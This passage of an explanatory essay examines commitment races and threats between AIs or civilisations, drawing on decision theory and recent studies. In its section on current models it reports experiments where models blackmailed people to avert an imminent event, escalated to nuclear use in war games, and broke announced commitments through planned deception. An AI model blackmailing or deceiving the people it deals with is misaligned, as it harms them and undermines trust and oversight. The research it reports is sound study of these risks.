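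In this version, agents can end up worse off just by thinking about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob cannot send messages but can reason about each other. The longer Alice thinks about Bob, the more likely she is to work out what he will commit to, and if she then adapts to it, she ends up with 2 units. If she commits before thinking about him, he may work out her commitment and yield. Each therefore wants to settle on a demand after as little thought as possible. Kokotajlo considers this acausal case especially dangerous because agents cannot bluff when others can observe their thoughts, and because the pressure to commit quickly is constant.

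The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this picture in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by Martín Soto. He argued that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant. With an updateless policy, Alice could learn that Bob had committed to taking 8 and still refuse to yield, provided that refusing was the better plan before she found out.

Soto agreed that such an agent can learn safely, but replied that it must still decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. Alice can avoid a clash by making her demand depend on Bob's, but that lets him exploit her. In the 10-unit example, her earlier self would face the same 60 percent threshold and would have to judge from early beliefs which side of it Bob was on. Soto argued that no rule gives the right answer for every set of early beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs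 may adopt policies that clash.

Another commenter suggested a compromise in which agents always let their own calculations influence their choices and are updateless only about outside observations. This would remove the penalty for thinking. Soto doubted that everyone would accept the restriction, since an agent that ignored it might be able to exploit those who followed it.

Soto also did not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem by itself. As an AI gets better at the board game Go, it can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be similar, because smarter agents would find better ways to cooperate and to gain an advantage. Their skill at cooperating might grow faster, but Soto pointed out that this is a further assumption.

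### A compulsory delay

If agents clash because they don't know about each other's commitments, a delay before commitments become binding might give them time to find out. A protocol called Boomerang uses such a delay and requires a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body.

Suppose Alice registers a commitment to take 8 of the 10 units. A second later, before he has seen hers, Bob registers the same commitment. Neither becomes binding for another minute, during which each person files a sealed decision to keep their commitment or withdraw it. Because Bob registered second, only he may make his decision depend on the other's. Alice files "keep", and Bob files "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". When they reveal their decisions at the end of the minute, Alice gets 8 units and Bob gets 2. In an ordinary race, both would have got nothing.

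The decisions have to stay secret until the delay ends, because if Alice could prove to Bob before then that she had filed "keep", she would in effect already be bound, and both would race to file first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, which gives Alice a strong reason not to reveal hers.

Another rule lets the two improve on a deal they reached in a hurry. If Bob thinks of an arrangement that would suit both of them better, he can register it, and Alice can withdraw her commitment on the condition that he goes through with it. Without that guarantee, she would be unwilling to give up the advantage of having registered first.

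Boomerang confines the race to the beginning and makes the worst outcome less likely, but Alice still gets four times as much as Bob for being a second earlier. Both improvements also depend on Bob choosing to yield. He could file an unconditional "keep" and hope that Alice backs down, especially if he wanted to look ruthless to future opponents. Alice might also get around the secrecy rule by announcing her decision and paying a trusted intermediary to file it for her. If the intermediary never reveals the key to the sealed message, nobody can prove what it contains, but anyone who trusts the intermediary will believe her.

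The more basic difficulty is that agents may be able to bind themselves outside the system. Before registering anything, Alice could rewrite her own code so that she will never withdraw a commitment. If Bob did the same, the minute's delay would achieve nothing, because the race would have taken place before they joined. The participants could agree to punish outside commitments, but each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. Such a system would probably be easiest to set up before anyone knew which agents would be fastest, because those agents would later have reason to oppose it.

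A delay also cannot help agents that never communicate. Two distant civilisations that only reason about each other have no shared register or clock, and each could commit before it had thought of waiting.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A seemingly simpler option is for everyone to promise in advance, "If I come second, I will yield." Two agents who made this promise would never clash as long as they could tell who came second. In Chicken, they can tell easily because there are only two moves. In real bargaining, an agent may not know what commitments others could make, or may not realise until much later that two commitments conflict.

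The promise also lets others exploit Bob. Anyone who learns that he will yield if he comes second has a reason to commit first, which leaves Bob with 2 units every time. He could protect himself with a tougher condition, such as "I will take 5 if you take 5, and otherwise I will refuse to deal." An opponent who reads this before committing has no reason to demand 8, but Bob gets nothing if the opponent has already committed to 8 without reading it.

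Whether the tougher condition is worthwhile depends on how many of Bob's opponents read his condition before they commit. Suppose a share r of them do, and the rest commit blindly to taking 8. Bob gets 5r units on average with the tougher condition, and 2 if he always yields, so he should choose the tougher condition if more than 40 percent of his opponents will read it. But each agent would rather set its condition first and have others read it, because the reader is the one who adapts. The race to make the first demand therefore becomes a race to set the first condition. If everyone fixes their conditions before looking at anyone else's, r falls to zero and the conditions deter nobody.

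Conditions can conflict just as demands can. In the example where Alice has no use for more than 6 units, she might promise to deal only with people who accept an equal split, while Bob promises to deal only with people who accept his 6.25. Each considers their own terms fair, and each will refuse the other's. Conditions can also be circular. If two agents each promise to be moderate only if the other is, they can keep their promises by both being moderate or by neither being moderate. They need a further, shared rule for choosing the better outcome.

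### Committing before looking

In April 2025, a post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) does not need to hurry to commit. On this view, an AI can think for almost as long as it likes about what to demand, as long as it commits before it simulates the other side and learns what that side has committed to. The only other deadline is that it must commit before it uses so much computing power to decide that others can no longer simulate it. Agents could therefore make careful commitments while deliberately not looking at each other's.

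Careful commitments might still overlap, so the post proposed punishments that increase with the size of the overlap. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percent of the pie for every percent its own share falls below 51. Each act of destruction increases the other side's shortfall, which leads to more destruction, until both are left with 47 percent. This destroys 6 percent of the pie in total, though their demands exceeded it by only 2 percent.

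The further punishment is meant to deter greedy demands. If each side only cut the other back to 49 percent, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk. It would get 70 percent from anyone who asked for only 30, and otherwise it would do no worse than if it had demanded less.

Under this rule, agents lose three times the overlap between their demands. If Alice demands 5 of 10 units and Bob demands 6.25, as they did under the two standards of fairness, their demands overlap by 1.25 and they lose 3.75. Once the overlap reaches a third of the total, nothing is left, so two agents who each demanded 8 units would still destroy everything. The proposal therefore relies on superintelligent agents having very similar ideas of what others will demand. The post predicted that they would, since each would allow for the other's biases as well as its own.

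The proposal also assumes that agents can think about bargaining without accurately imagining whom they will bargain with. The author soon began to worry about this assumption, and by 13 April put the chance that the proposal works at 75 percent. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw.

Suppose Alice has committed to punishing excessive demands, but is considering an exception for opponents who irrevocably committed to an ultimatum before they could know she would make the exception. She would yield to these opponents and get a small share instead of a ruinous fight. The exception cannot have encouraged them, because they didn't know about it when they committed, so adding it seems to be pure gain. But if other careful agents reason as Alice does, an agent benefits from committing to an ultimatum, provided it does so without working out that it will benefit. Agents that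 commit after hardly any thought would then do better than those that think carefully, and the race to commit early would return.

The author still thought that graduated punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but no longer thought the race would be easy to avoid. A commenter had suggested that refusing ultimatums could also deter them, by punishing the earlier decision to make them. This works only if those deciding whether to issue an ultimatum can anticipate the refusal. At first, the author thought an agent too simple to simulate the one refusing could not do this. The author later allowed that a complex mind might decide by simpler rules that a simpler mind could predict, but was less confident than before that commitment races end fairly.

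## Why might a young civilisation be more exposed than an old one?

A young civilisation may be able to make permanent commitments before it knows which ones are wise, while an old one has had longer to study the question. This is the main reason to think that youth increases the threat discount, though youth may also offer some protection.

### Committing too early

Suppose a civilisation must choose a permanent rule for dealing with threats, and a bad rule would reduce its long-run value by 20 units. If it chooses today, it has a 40 percent chance of choosing badly, so its expected loss is 8. After a century of study, the chance would fall to 5 percent and the expected loss to 1. But if a rival bound itself first during that century, the civilisation would have to give up 30 units. Waiting is better only if the chance of such a rival is below about 24 percent. People who worry about young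 civilisations tend to think that hasty choices are usually bad and that rivals may be close, while those who worry less tend to think there will be plenty of time.

Ability in other fields may not prevent a young civilisation from making bad early choices. An AI can become a superb engineer by solving problems that don't react to its reasoning, but in a commitment race the other side does react, and learning more can leave an agent worse off. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that neither skill at single-agent problems nor skill at getting a group to cooperate for its shared benefit implies skill at commitment races.

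Practice is also scarce. An AI may attempt a huge number of programming tasks during training and learn from its failures, but it gets one attempt at a permanent commitment, and the consequences may not appear until long afterwards.

People could also build their own mistakes into early AIs. Suppose developers think an equal split is fair, so they train an AI to insist on one and to punish anyone who demands more. If they add no safeguard for meeting an agent with a different standard of fairness, they may recreate the clash between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Even if they later notice the problem, the AI could already have made its commitment irrevocable.

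AIs that learn from people, or defer to them, may be no better than people at handling threats. Many people would pay a ransom, and governments sometimes negotiate with terrorists despite saying they never will. Future threats may also look nothing like those that human instincts evolved to handle. Kokotajlo has said that if AI leads to a really nasty conflict on Earth, there is a good chance, possibly more than even, that the cause will be AIs deferring to humans on these questions. He puts much of the remaining probability on people building the simple consequentialists he described.

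Human habits could protect early AIs too. People often resist bullies out of pride or a sense of fairness, without calculating whether resisting benefits them, and an AI might learn this from them. Kokotajlo thinks few agents start out as pure consequentialists, because evolution and culture leave them with some defences against exploitation. Extortion is less profitable if most agents have such defences. He also expects advanced AIs to cooperate better than humans do. He still treats commitment races as one of his highest priorities, because he is far from certain that these advantages are strong enough.

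### Facing agents that understand you better

An older or more capable agent may be able to model a young civilisation in detail, while the young one knows almost nothing about it. Suppose Alice is now an old civilisation with 100 young neighbours, of which 10 would yield to a threat and 90 would refuse. As before, she demands 10 units, a target that refuses loses 40, and she loses 2 each time she punishes a refusal. If she cannot tell her neighbours apart, she would gain 100 units and lose 180 by threatening them all, so she leaves them alone.

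Now suppose Alice can predict each neighbour's answer with 90 percent accuracy. She correctly picks out 9 of the 10 that would yield, and wrongly picks out 9 of the 90 that would refuse. She gains 90 units from threatening these 18 and spends 18. The neighbours lose 450 units, including 360 lost by those that refuse. Threats that would otherwise not be worth making are now profitable because she can choose her targets. With perfect predictions, she would threaten only the ten that yield, so moderately good predictions do the most harm in this example.

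A more capable agent might also find loopholes in a civilisation's resolve never to give in to threats. The civilisation needs a test of what counts as a threat, and threats are hard to separate from offers even in simple cases. An agent that could simulate the civilisation in detail could try thousands of proposals until it found an extortionate one that passed the test.

The demands could also be greater than any human extortioner can make. People who exploit others usually have to keep them alive and reasonably willing to work, and spend resources on preventing rebellion. An extortioner could instead demand that a young civilisation build an AI with the extortioner's own goals and hand over control. The extortioner would then no longer need the civilisation's cooperation. An old civilisation might be harder to take over in this way if it had already settled who controlled its most powerful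 machines.

But ignorance can also be an advantage, as it was for Schelling's bargainer who could not receive messages. If a young civilisation committed to demanding the larger share without being able to read its older neighbour, the neighbour might see this and settle for the smaller one. If the neighbour had instead committed long ago to punishing such demands, both would lose.

### Can the problem wait for later AIs?

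An obvious response is to leave these questions to AIs that will be much better at answering them. DiGiovanni expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds the arguments he responds to unconvincing and overconfident. In replies to readers, he agreed that some of the work could safely wait, though less than they suggested.

His main reason is timing. Early AIs might enter commitment races before they can reason about them any better than human specialists. People may also make important decisions before AIs can reason that well, as the developers with the fairness rule did, and somebody has to know enough to advise them against doing so. He adds that people need some idea of how large the risk is even if their AIs are obedient, because an obedient AI that responds rationally to its incentives could still end up in a conflict. Its owners must therefore decide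 how cautiously to use it.

DiGiovanni also doubts that AIs will all converge on one correct decision theory, at least before they face high-stakes choices. An AI could sincerely try to do what people want and still think it rational to take a gamble that they consider reckless. He suggests that people could at least instruct AIs to be cautious with such problems whenever the AIs might have to decide without asking a human. But the humans who write these instructions, or answer the AIs' questions, would need to understand the problems themselves.

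Some defences also take time to prepare. An agent that wants others to trust its cooperative commitments may need to make them verifiable before a crisis begins. It may also need training in advance to adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from its real ones. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests surrogate goals on language models. DiGiovanni is less sure how much this reason for greater exposure matters.

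People could leave the choice of a permanent bargaining strategy to later AIs and concentrate for now on preventing irreversible mistakes. Kokotajlo suggests that the AIs could delay too, by deliberately not thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until the AIs have a better theory. The proposal to think carefully before looking at opponents relied on the same idea, and opponents who commit after hardly any thought were a problem for it. A delay therefore helps most when no such opponent is likely to appear soon.

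### Rivals on Earth, in space and beyond contact

Earth already has rival governments, companies and AIs that can communicate with each other and harm things the others value, so they need little more than a credible commitment to threaten one another. All of them would count as young, and none would necessarily understand the others better, although one AI could pull ahead quickly. Delay is also most harmful here, because a rival can use the time to commit first.

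Earth does have some protection that space may lack. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. A powerful government or international body might suppress extortion by AIs in the same way. This would not work if the extortioner was the most powerful state, or an AI that no state could control.

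Aliens can threaten a civilisation only if they have noticed it and can reach it with a message or a weapon. Nobody has found evidence that any such aliens exist. Distance would also delay contact. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and exchanging messages with someone 1,000 light years away takes 2,000 years. If a civilisation's youth lasted for a century after it first became detectable, only rivals within 50 light years could notice it and reply in time.

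A civilisation loses the benefit of this distance if it binds itself while it is still alone. Like the commitments of Kokotajlo's two AIs, one made in its first decade could still be in force when it met its first neighbour a million years later. Its exposure to threats from space therefore probably depends most on whether it can resist making permanent commitments that it doesn't yet need. If it can, it will meet its neighbours when it is old and has had time to think, though by then it will also have more territory to lose and more neighbours who might want that territory.

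Acausal extortion needs no contact, but each side must be able to model the other. The threatener needs reason to believe that its target exists, some way to predict whether the target will comply, and the ability to do something the target would hate. The target has to work out that the threat exists and what the threatener demands. It must also reason acausally, because a causal reasoner would ignore the threat.

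A young civilisation probably doesn't know enough about distant agents to respond to their threats. People can imagine an agent that will harm someone unless they build enormous statues, but they can just as easily imagine one that would punish them for building any. Unless they know which agents exist and what those agents want, they have no particular demand to comply with. A threatener that could simulate them would see this and would gain nothing by threatening them, because they could never learn its terms. Either side can also prevent such a threat from working by choosing not to model the other.

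This protection weakens as a civilisation gains computing power. Acausal extortion may therefore be most dangerous some time after a civilisation's earliest youth, when it can first model distant agents in detail but has not decided how to respond to them. An AI that began exploring such questions out of curiosity could make that period start sooner. A civilisation that settled its policy beforehand would pass through the period more safely, if a good policy exists.

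### How present AI agents make threats

If people build AGI soon, its first versions may resemble today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In several experiments, researchers have put such models in situations where they could threaten someone.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, placed models from several companies in simulated jobs where they faced obstacles to their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from Anthropic's report on these experiments, *Agentic Misalignment*. Models from every major company tested would do at least some of the harmful things a disloyal employee might do. In the blackmail experiments, a model could use sensitive information against someone to try to prevent an imminent event. Some models chose harmful actions even while acknowledging they were unethical.

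At the time, Anthropic knew of no models using blackmail outside experiments. Its scenarios gave the models a motive and the means, so the results show that models can resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often they would face such a situation in ordinary use.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that this behaviour comes from training data rather than malice. Language models learn from contracts, treaties, ultimatums and disputes, in which people often use their power over others to extract concessions. On this view, a model that blackmails someone is reproducing what people tend to do when the stakes are high and they have few other options. Training a model to be polite makes such behaviour rarer in familiar situations but doesn't remove what the model has learned. The experiments cannot establish this explanation, but if it is right,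 early AIs could bring human habits of coercion into conflicts that lack the usual human restraints, regardless of whose values they served.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied threats over a longer period by having models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, each side publicly announced a move and privately chose its actual move, which could be different, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

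In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes, and after 18 percent of the actions at or above the level of tactical use.

Models de-escalated in these games by fighting less. Eight of the options involved conceding something to the opponent, and no model chose any of them in any game. This corresponds to the case in the earlier table where no target gives in, which is where threats destroy the most value. Unlike Alice, though, a player could still gain territory by fighting.

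One model, GPT-5.2, behaved very differently under time pressure. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and usually held back even when it was losing. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint did not predict the change. A commitment race also puts agents under time pressure, so an AI's restraint in ordinary tests may be a poor guide to how it would act in such a race.

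Payne's scenarios may have encouraged some of this. In one, a leader learned that an opportunity might not come again, and in others, backing down in a crisis could cost a country its allies. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. A model trained on many accounts of Cold War crises might also have been continuing the story in the way that best fit.

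The games are also too few to support general rules about credibility. Payne suggests that conflict can speed up when both sides believe each other's threats. When Claude Sonnet 4 played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game ended after 7 turns. GPT-5.2 also found its copy highly credible, but that game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. What each side had committed to do seems to have mattered more than how credible it was.

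Models recommend nuclear weapons much less often when asked a single question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 invented scenarios, 76 of which were about escalating a crisis. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

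In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64 percent of its games. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a game offers many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question. Still, the contrast suggests that an opponent, a running score and a deadline can bring out behaviour that single questions do not.

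The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer on all five attempts at a crisis question only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A policy deters others only if they can predict it. An AI that unpredictably refused some threats and gave in to others would attract threats and sometimes suffer for refusing them. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary, and developers could make later systems more consistent. Consistency would not make them peaceful, however. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

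### How they meet threats and read each other

Some current agents seem to resist threats quite well. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent used threats and other pressure to try to get a second agent to approve something it was assessing. When the second agent refused, it usually pointed out the threat and said it had no bearing on the assessment. Even when it approved, it did not give the threat as a reason, though an AI's stated reason may differ from the actual cause of its choice. An assessor can also easily justify ignoring threats because its job is to judge something on its merits, whereas an agent dividing resources with a rival has no such rule to rely on.

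AI agents may also misunderstand each other's commitments. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games of ten rounds each. Before acting, each agent wrote a private plan and then publicly announced what it would do. Agents that broke their word had mostly planned to, in over 90 percent of cases in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be honest throughout one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

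Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding. This gave some agents an advantage that lasted from the first round through the tenth. Like the two AIs with different definitions of bullying, these agents followed incompatible conventions, and repeated play did not correct the difference. Mixed groups of early AIs could have similar trouble unless their developers test them together before deployment. However, the announcements in these games were not actually binding, so the results show how agents interpret promises but not how they would treat verified commitments.

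Reading each other's code could provide that verification. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The researchers gave models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when all the meaningful names in the code were replaced with random strings.

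That is close to the accuracy at which Alice's threats against her 100 neighbours became profitable. But these programs were short and readable, and the models were worse at predicting those that made random choices. Predicting an advanced AI, let alone a civilisation, would be far harder. On the other hand, o4-mini was an early example of a model trained to reason at length, so its score is weak evidence of the limits of later systems.

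Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let the agents revise them after seeing their opponent's code. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not score much better than those opponents. The agents told not to deceive mostly wrote defences, and lost only a moderate amount to the others.

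These results suggest that openness can help well-meaning agents protect themselves, but the results depended on the game. In a model that used the scores to predict which kinds of agent would spread through a population, the honest agents could last in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that cared only about their score displaced everyone else.

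Neither game tested extortion, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every ten moves. Most of them soon relied less on reading their opponents' code and more on what had happened in earlier rounds. A young civilisation that made a permanent commitment to a stranger would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

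## Does a policy of refusing threats protect a civilisation?

Threats are worth making only if some targets give in, so a civilisation known to refuse them should receive few. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes how an AGI could adopt such a policy by publicly changing its own goals so that it would strongly dislike giving in to blackmail. If blackmailers believed that it would never give in, even when it took their threats seriously, they would probably leave it alone. This protection depends on how well blackmailers can tell who would give in.

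### How accurate the threatener must be

Suppose Alice predicts each target's policy correctly with probability a, threatens only the targets she expects to yield, and always carries out her threats. She demands 10 units, and a target who refuses loses 40. A target whose policy is to refuse hears from her only when she mispredicts, so it loses 40(1 − a) on average. A target whose policy is to yield hears from her when she predicts correctly, so it loses 10a. Refusing is the better policy when

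40(1 − a) < 10a, or equivalently a > 0.8.

| Alice's accuracy | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

Refusers therefore want Alice to judge them accurately. Targets who would yield want to look like refusers, and the better they pretend, the more often she misjudges both groups. A civilisation that means to refuse has reason to make its policy easy to verify before anyone chooses whom to threaten.

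The larger the threatened loss, the more accurate Alice's predictions must be for refusal to be the better policy. If refusing means losing H and yielding means losing D, refusal is better only when her accuracy, a, is above H/(H + D). With a threatened loss of 400 instead of 40, she would have to be right more than 97.6 percent of the time, and with a loss of 4,000, more than 99.75 percent. Refusal is therefore riskiest against agents that can do enormous harm, unless they are also extremely good at predicting others.

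The policy works better when others adopt it too. Alice loses 2 units each time she punishes a refusal, so if everyone refused, she would have no reason to threaten anyone. But if she predicts who will yield with 80 percent accuracy, she gains on average as long as more than 1 target in 21 would yield. At 90 percent, the threshold falls to 1 in 46. A few yielders can therefore keep threats profitable, and refusers then still suffer when she mistakes them for yielders. Each new refuser makes threats slightly less profitable and so helps protect other targets, but a civilisation that considers only its own losses will ignore this benefit.

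### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Anyone who adopts this policy must be prepared to follow it even when it has failed to deter a threat. Alice threatens a refuser only when she has made a mistake, and by then giving in would save the refuser 30 units.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's intentions. One has a bomb that could destroy the island. He always carries out his threats, and he uses them to force the other to work for him. The worker can escape by turning himself into someone who ignores threats, because the bomber would then have nothing to gain by threatening him. The worker makes this change, which Parfit thought was rational. But one day the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The worker refuses, and both die. Parfit held that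 this refusal was irrational, even though it came from a disposition that had been rational to acquire.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree with that last step. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they argue that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. In their examples, an agent called Fiona follows this theory and would refuse a blackmailer's demand even after receiving a blackmail letter. The blackmailer can predict this and so doesn't send one.

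The difference from causal decision theory lies in what the agent imagines changing. Write V for the value of the outcome. A causal reasoner chooses the act that maximises

E(V | do(my act = this act), what I have observed),

and a functional reasoner chooses the one that maximises

E(V | do(my procedure's output on these inputs = this act)).

The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it. When Bob reasons causally, he sets his own act. Alice's prediction doesn't depend on that act, so it stays the same and he pays. When he reasons functionally, he sets what his decision procedure returns. Alice made her prediction by working out what that procedure would return, so her prediction changes too. If the procedure returns "refuse", a perfectly accurate Alice would not have sent the threat.

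Under the theory, Bob can hold a letter and still give weight to a situation in which it never came, though this may seem odd. He can do so because the letter is one of the inputs to his procedure, and he does not use it to rule out the possibilities in which Alice predicted differently.

Functional decision theory tells Bob to yield to some threats. If he thinks that Alice's predictions are 70 percent accurate, for example, he loses 12 units on average by refusing and 7 by yielding. The advice also depends on his knowing how her threat is connected to his reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* notes that Pearl gave a convincing account of how to discover causal connections from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for this other kind of connection. The paper calls this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. It also tests the theory only on agents that understand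 their situation correctly. If Bob believed that Alice had predicted his response when in fact she threatens everybody, the theory would lead him to refuse and lose 40 units.

### Threateners who ignore predictions

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin analyse a version of Chicken in which a driver faces an opponent who may be one of two types. The normal type predicts what the driver will do and swerves if the driver won't. The "crazy" type always drives straight on. The driver loses nothing if the opponent swerves, 1 if he swerves himself, and 10 if they crash. He should therefore plan to swerve if the chance of meeting the crazy type is above 1 in 10.

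Suppose a share c of the threateners Bob might meet will threaten him whatever they predict, and the rest predict his response perfectly. By the same reasoning, he loses 40c on average if he always refuses and 10 if he always yields, so refusing is better only if c is below 25 percent. If the predictors are right 90 percent of the time, this limit falls to about 14 percent. If they are right 80 percent of the time, yielding is better when even a small share of threateners ignore predictions.

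Such threateners need not be crazy. A reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold to protect himself from an opponent who throws out the steering wheel. Alice could likewise choose never to find out who would refuse. She would then waste 2 units on every refuser. But if her targets know that she threatens everyone and always follows through, refusing no longer deters her, and each target must choose between losing 10 by giving in and losing 40 by refusing.

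Alice's rule of always threatening and Bob's rule of always refusing are therefore rival commitments, which can clash as in any other commitment race.

Kokotajlo accepts that an agent that never gives in to threats can still be hurt. Others can't exploit it, he says, because exploitation means that the exploiter gains. But in a commitment race, some agents may already have bound themselves to harm anyone who doesn't surrender, because that looked like a good bet at the time. Such agents are probably uncommon, since they must be willing to fight everyone who has committed not to surrender, but those with little to lose may do so.

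### Recognising a threat

A policy of refusing threats also needs a test for what counts as a threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of an AGI that wants to resist blackmail but still be able to bribe some of its enemies to become allies. Giving in to blackmail and bribing an enemy both involve paying someone who would otherwise act against it. If the AGI changed its goals to rule out all such payments, it could no longer gain allies this way.

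Law enforcement raises a similar difficulty. Governments threaten people with fines and prison, and spend money to carry out these punishments. If everyone ignored every threat, the punishments would deter no one. Most people would want a refusal policy to exempt legitimate punishment, but then the policy depends on what the agent considers legitimate, and an extortioner may claim to be enforcing a rule of its own.

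Even Bob's refusal can look like a threat. Suppose he and Alice have 10 units to divide, and he announces that he will reject any split that gives him less than 5. If she offers him 4, rejecting it leaves both worse off, so his announcement fits the definition of a threat. Alice may think she is entitled to 6, perhaps because she did more of the work, and have her own policy of refusing threats. They would then clash as Kokotajlo's two AIs did over their definitions of bullying, even if both had promised never to threaten anyone.

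A stricter test would not solve this, and it would also lose Bob some honest trade. If his test rejects a fifth of honest offers, and each is worth 5 units to him, he loses an average of 1 unit per honest offer. After ten honest offers, he has lost as much as he would have by giving in to Alice once.

More capable agents may also look for extortionate proposals that pass the test. Kokotajlo suggests that the search itself could count as exploitation under the test. Bob would then reject any proposal he knew came from such a search, so only a search he didn't know about could succeed. Bob could also let the test develop as he learned more, while applying the existing test to any reasoning that led him to change it. Kokotajlo does not think this part of the problem is very hard, and adds that anyone facing an opponent that much more intelligent is probably in serious trouble anyway.

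### Beliefs fixed too early

Whether Bob should refuse depends on how accurate threateners' predictions are and how many threateners ignore them. Updateless decision theory tells him to choose his policy from an earlier standpoint, so the policy depends on his early estimates of these numbers, which are part of his starting beliefs, or *prior*. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto in effect argues that the theory moves the problem of commitment into the prior without solving it.

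Suppose Bob's early self guesses that 10 percent of threateners ignore predictions and the rest predict perfectly. He adopts a policy of refusing threats and expects to lose 4 units instead of the 10 he would lose by yielding. If the true figure is 40 percent, he will lose 16. An ordinary agent would notice that it was receiving more threats than expected and change its mind. Bob could decide in advance to start yielding if he receives many threats, but then threateners who can predict him have a reason to send many.

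Bob also can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If his method for deciding depends on what he has learned, others can manipulate it. Otherwise, he still has to rely on his prior.

Soto compares fully updateless agents to gamblers who always make the bet with the highest expected winnings, and so risk losing everything if their beliefs are wrong. More adaptable agents avoid the worst conflicts but may lose most of their resources to extortion. He does not claim to know which kind would do better in the long run. He thinks it is less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences could easily reach efficient bargains without falling into commitment races.

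Several readers defended updatelessness. One argued that if Bob learns that Alice has committed to taking 8 of 10 units, he should still refuse often enough that she would have done better to cooperate. In this reader's view, Bob should also consider that he might be a simulation that Alice is running in her mind to find out how the real Bob would respond. If the simulated Bob refuses, the real one may never face the demand.

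Soto agreed that this can work if agents start with suitable beliefs, but saw no reason to expect Alice to adopt Bob's idea of fairness in response. Alice could instead decide to punish anyone whose idea of fairness was too far from her own, hoping that Bob would adopt hers. Each would be trying to shape the other's incentives, and which attempt looks wiser again depends on the prior.

Another reader concluded that decision theorists want something impossible, because problems with several players don't reduce to problems with one. Soto largely agreed, but added that practical measures might still make the problem much smaller, conceivably almost nothing. So he argues that updatelessness doesn't guarantee safety, which could be true even if most encounters go well.

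### Commitments that allow for new ideas

Macé and colleagues consider an agent whose early beliefs are incomplete as well as uncertain. In their game of Chicken, suppose it has never occurred to Bob that an opponent might drive straight on whatever Bob does. He adopts a rule of never swerving, because he expects every opponent to predict this and give way. Then one doesn't give way, and Bob thinks for the first time of this "crazy" type of opponent.

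A *closed-minded* updateless agent would ignore the new idea and keep to its rule. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given the crazy type at the beginning, if it had thought of it then, and follows the best policy under that revised prior. The opponent's behaviour matters only because it brought the new possibility to mind, and the agent does not treat it as evidence about which type it is facing.

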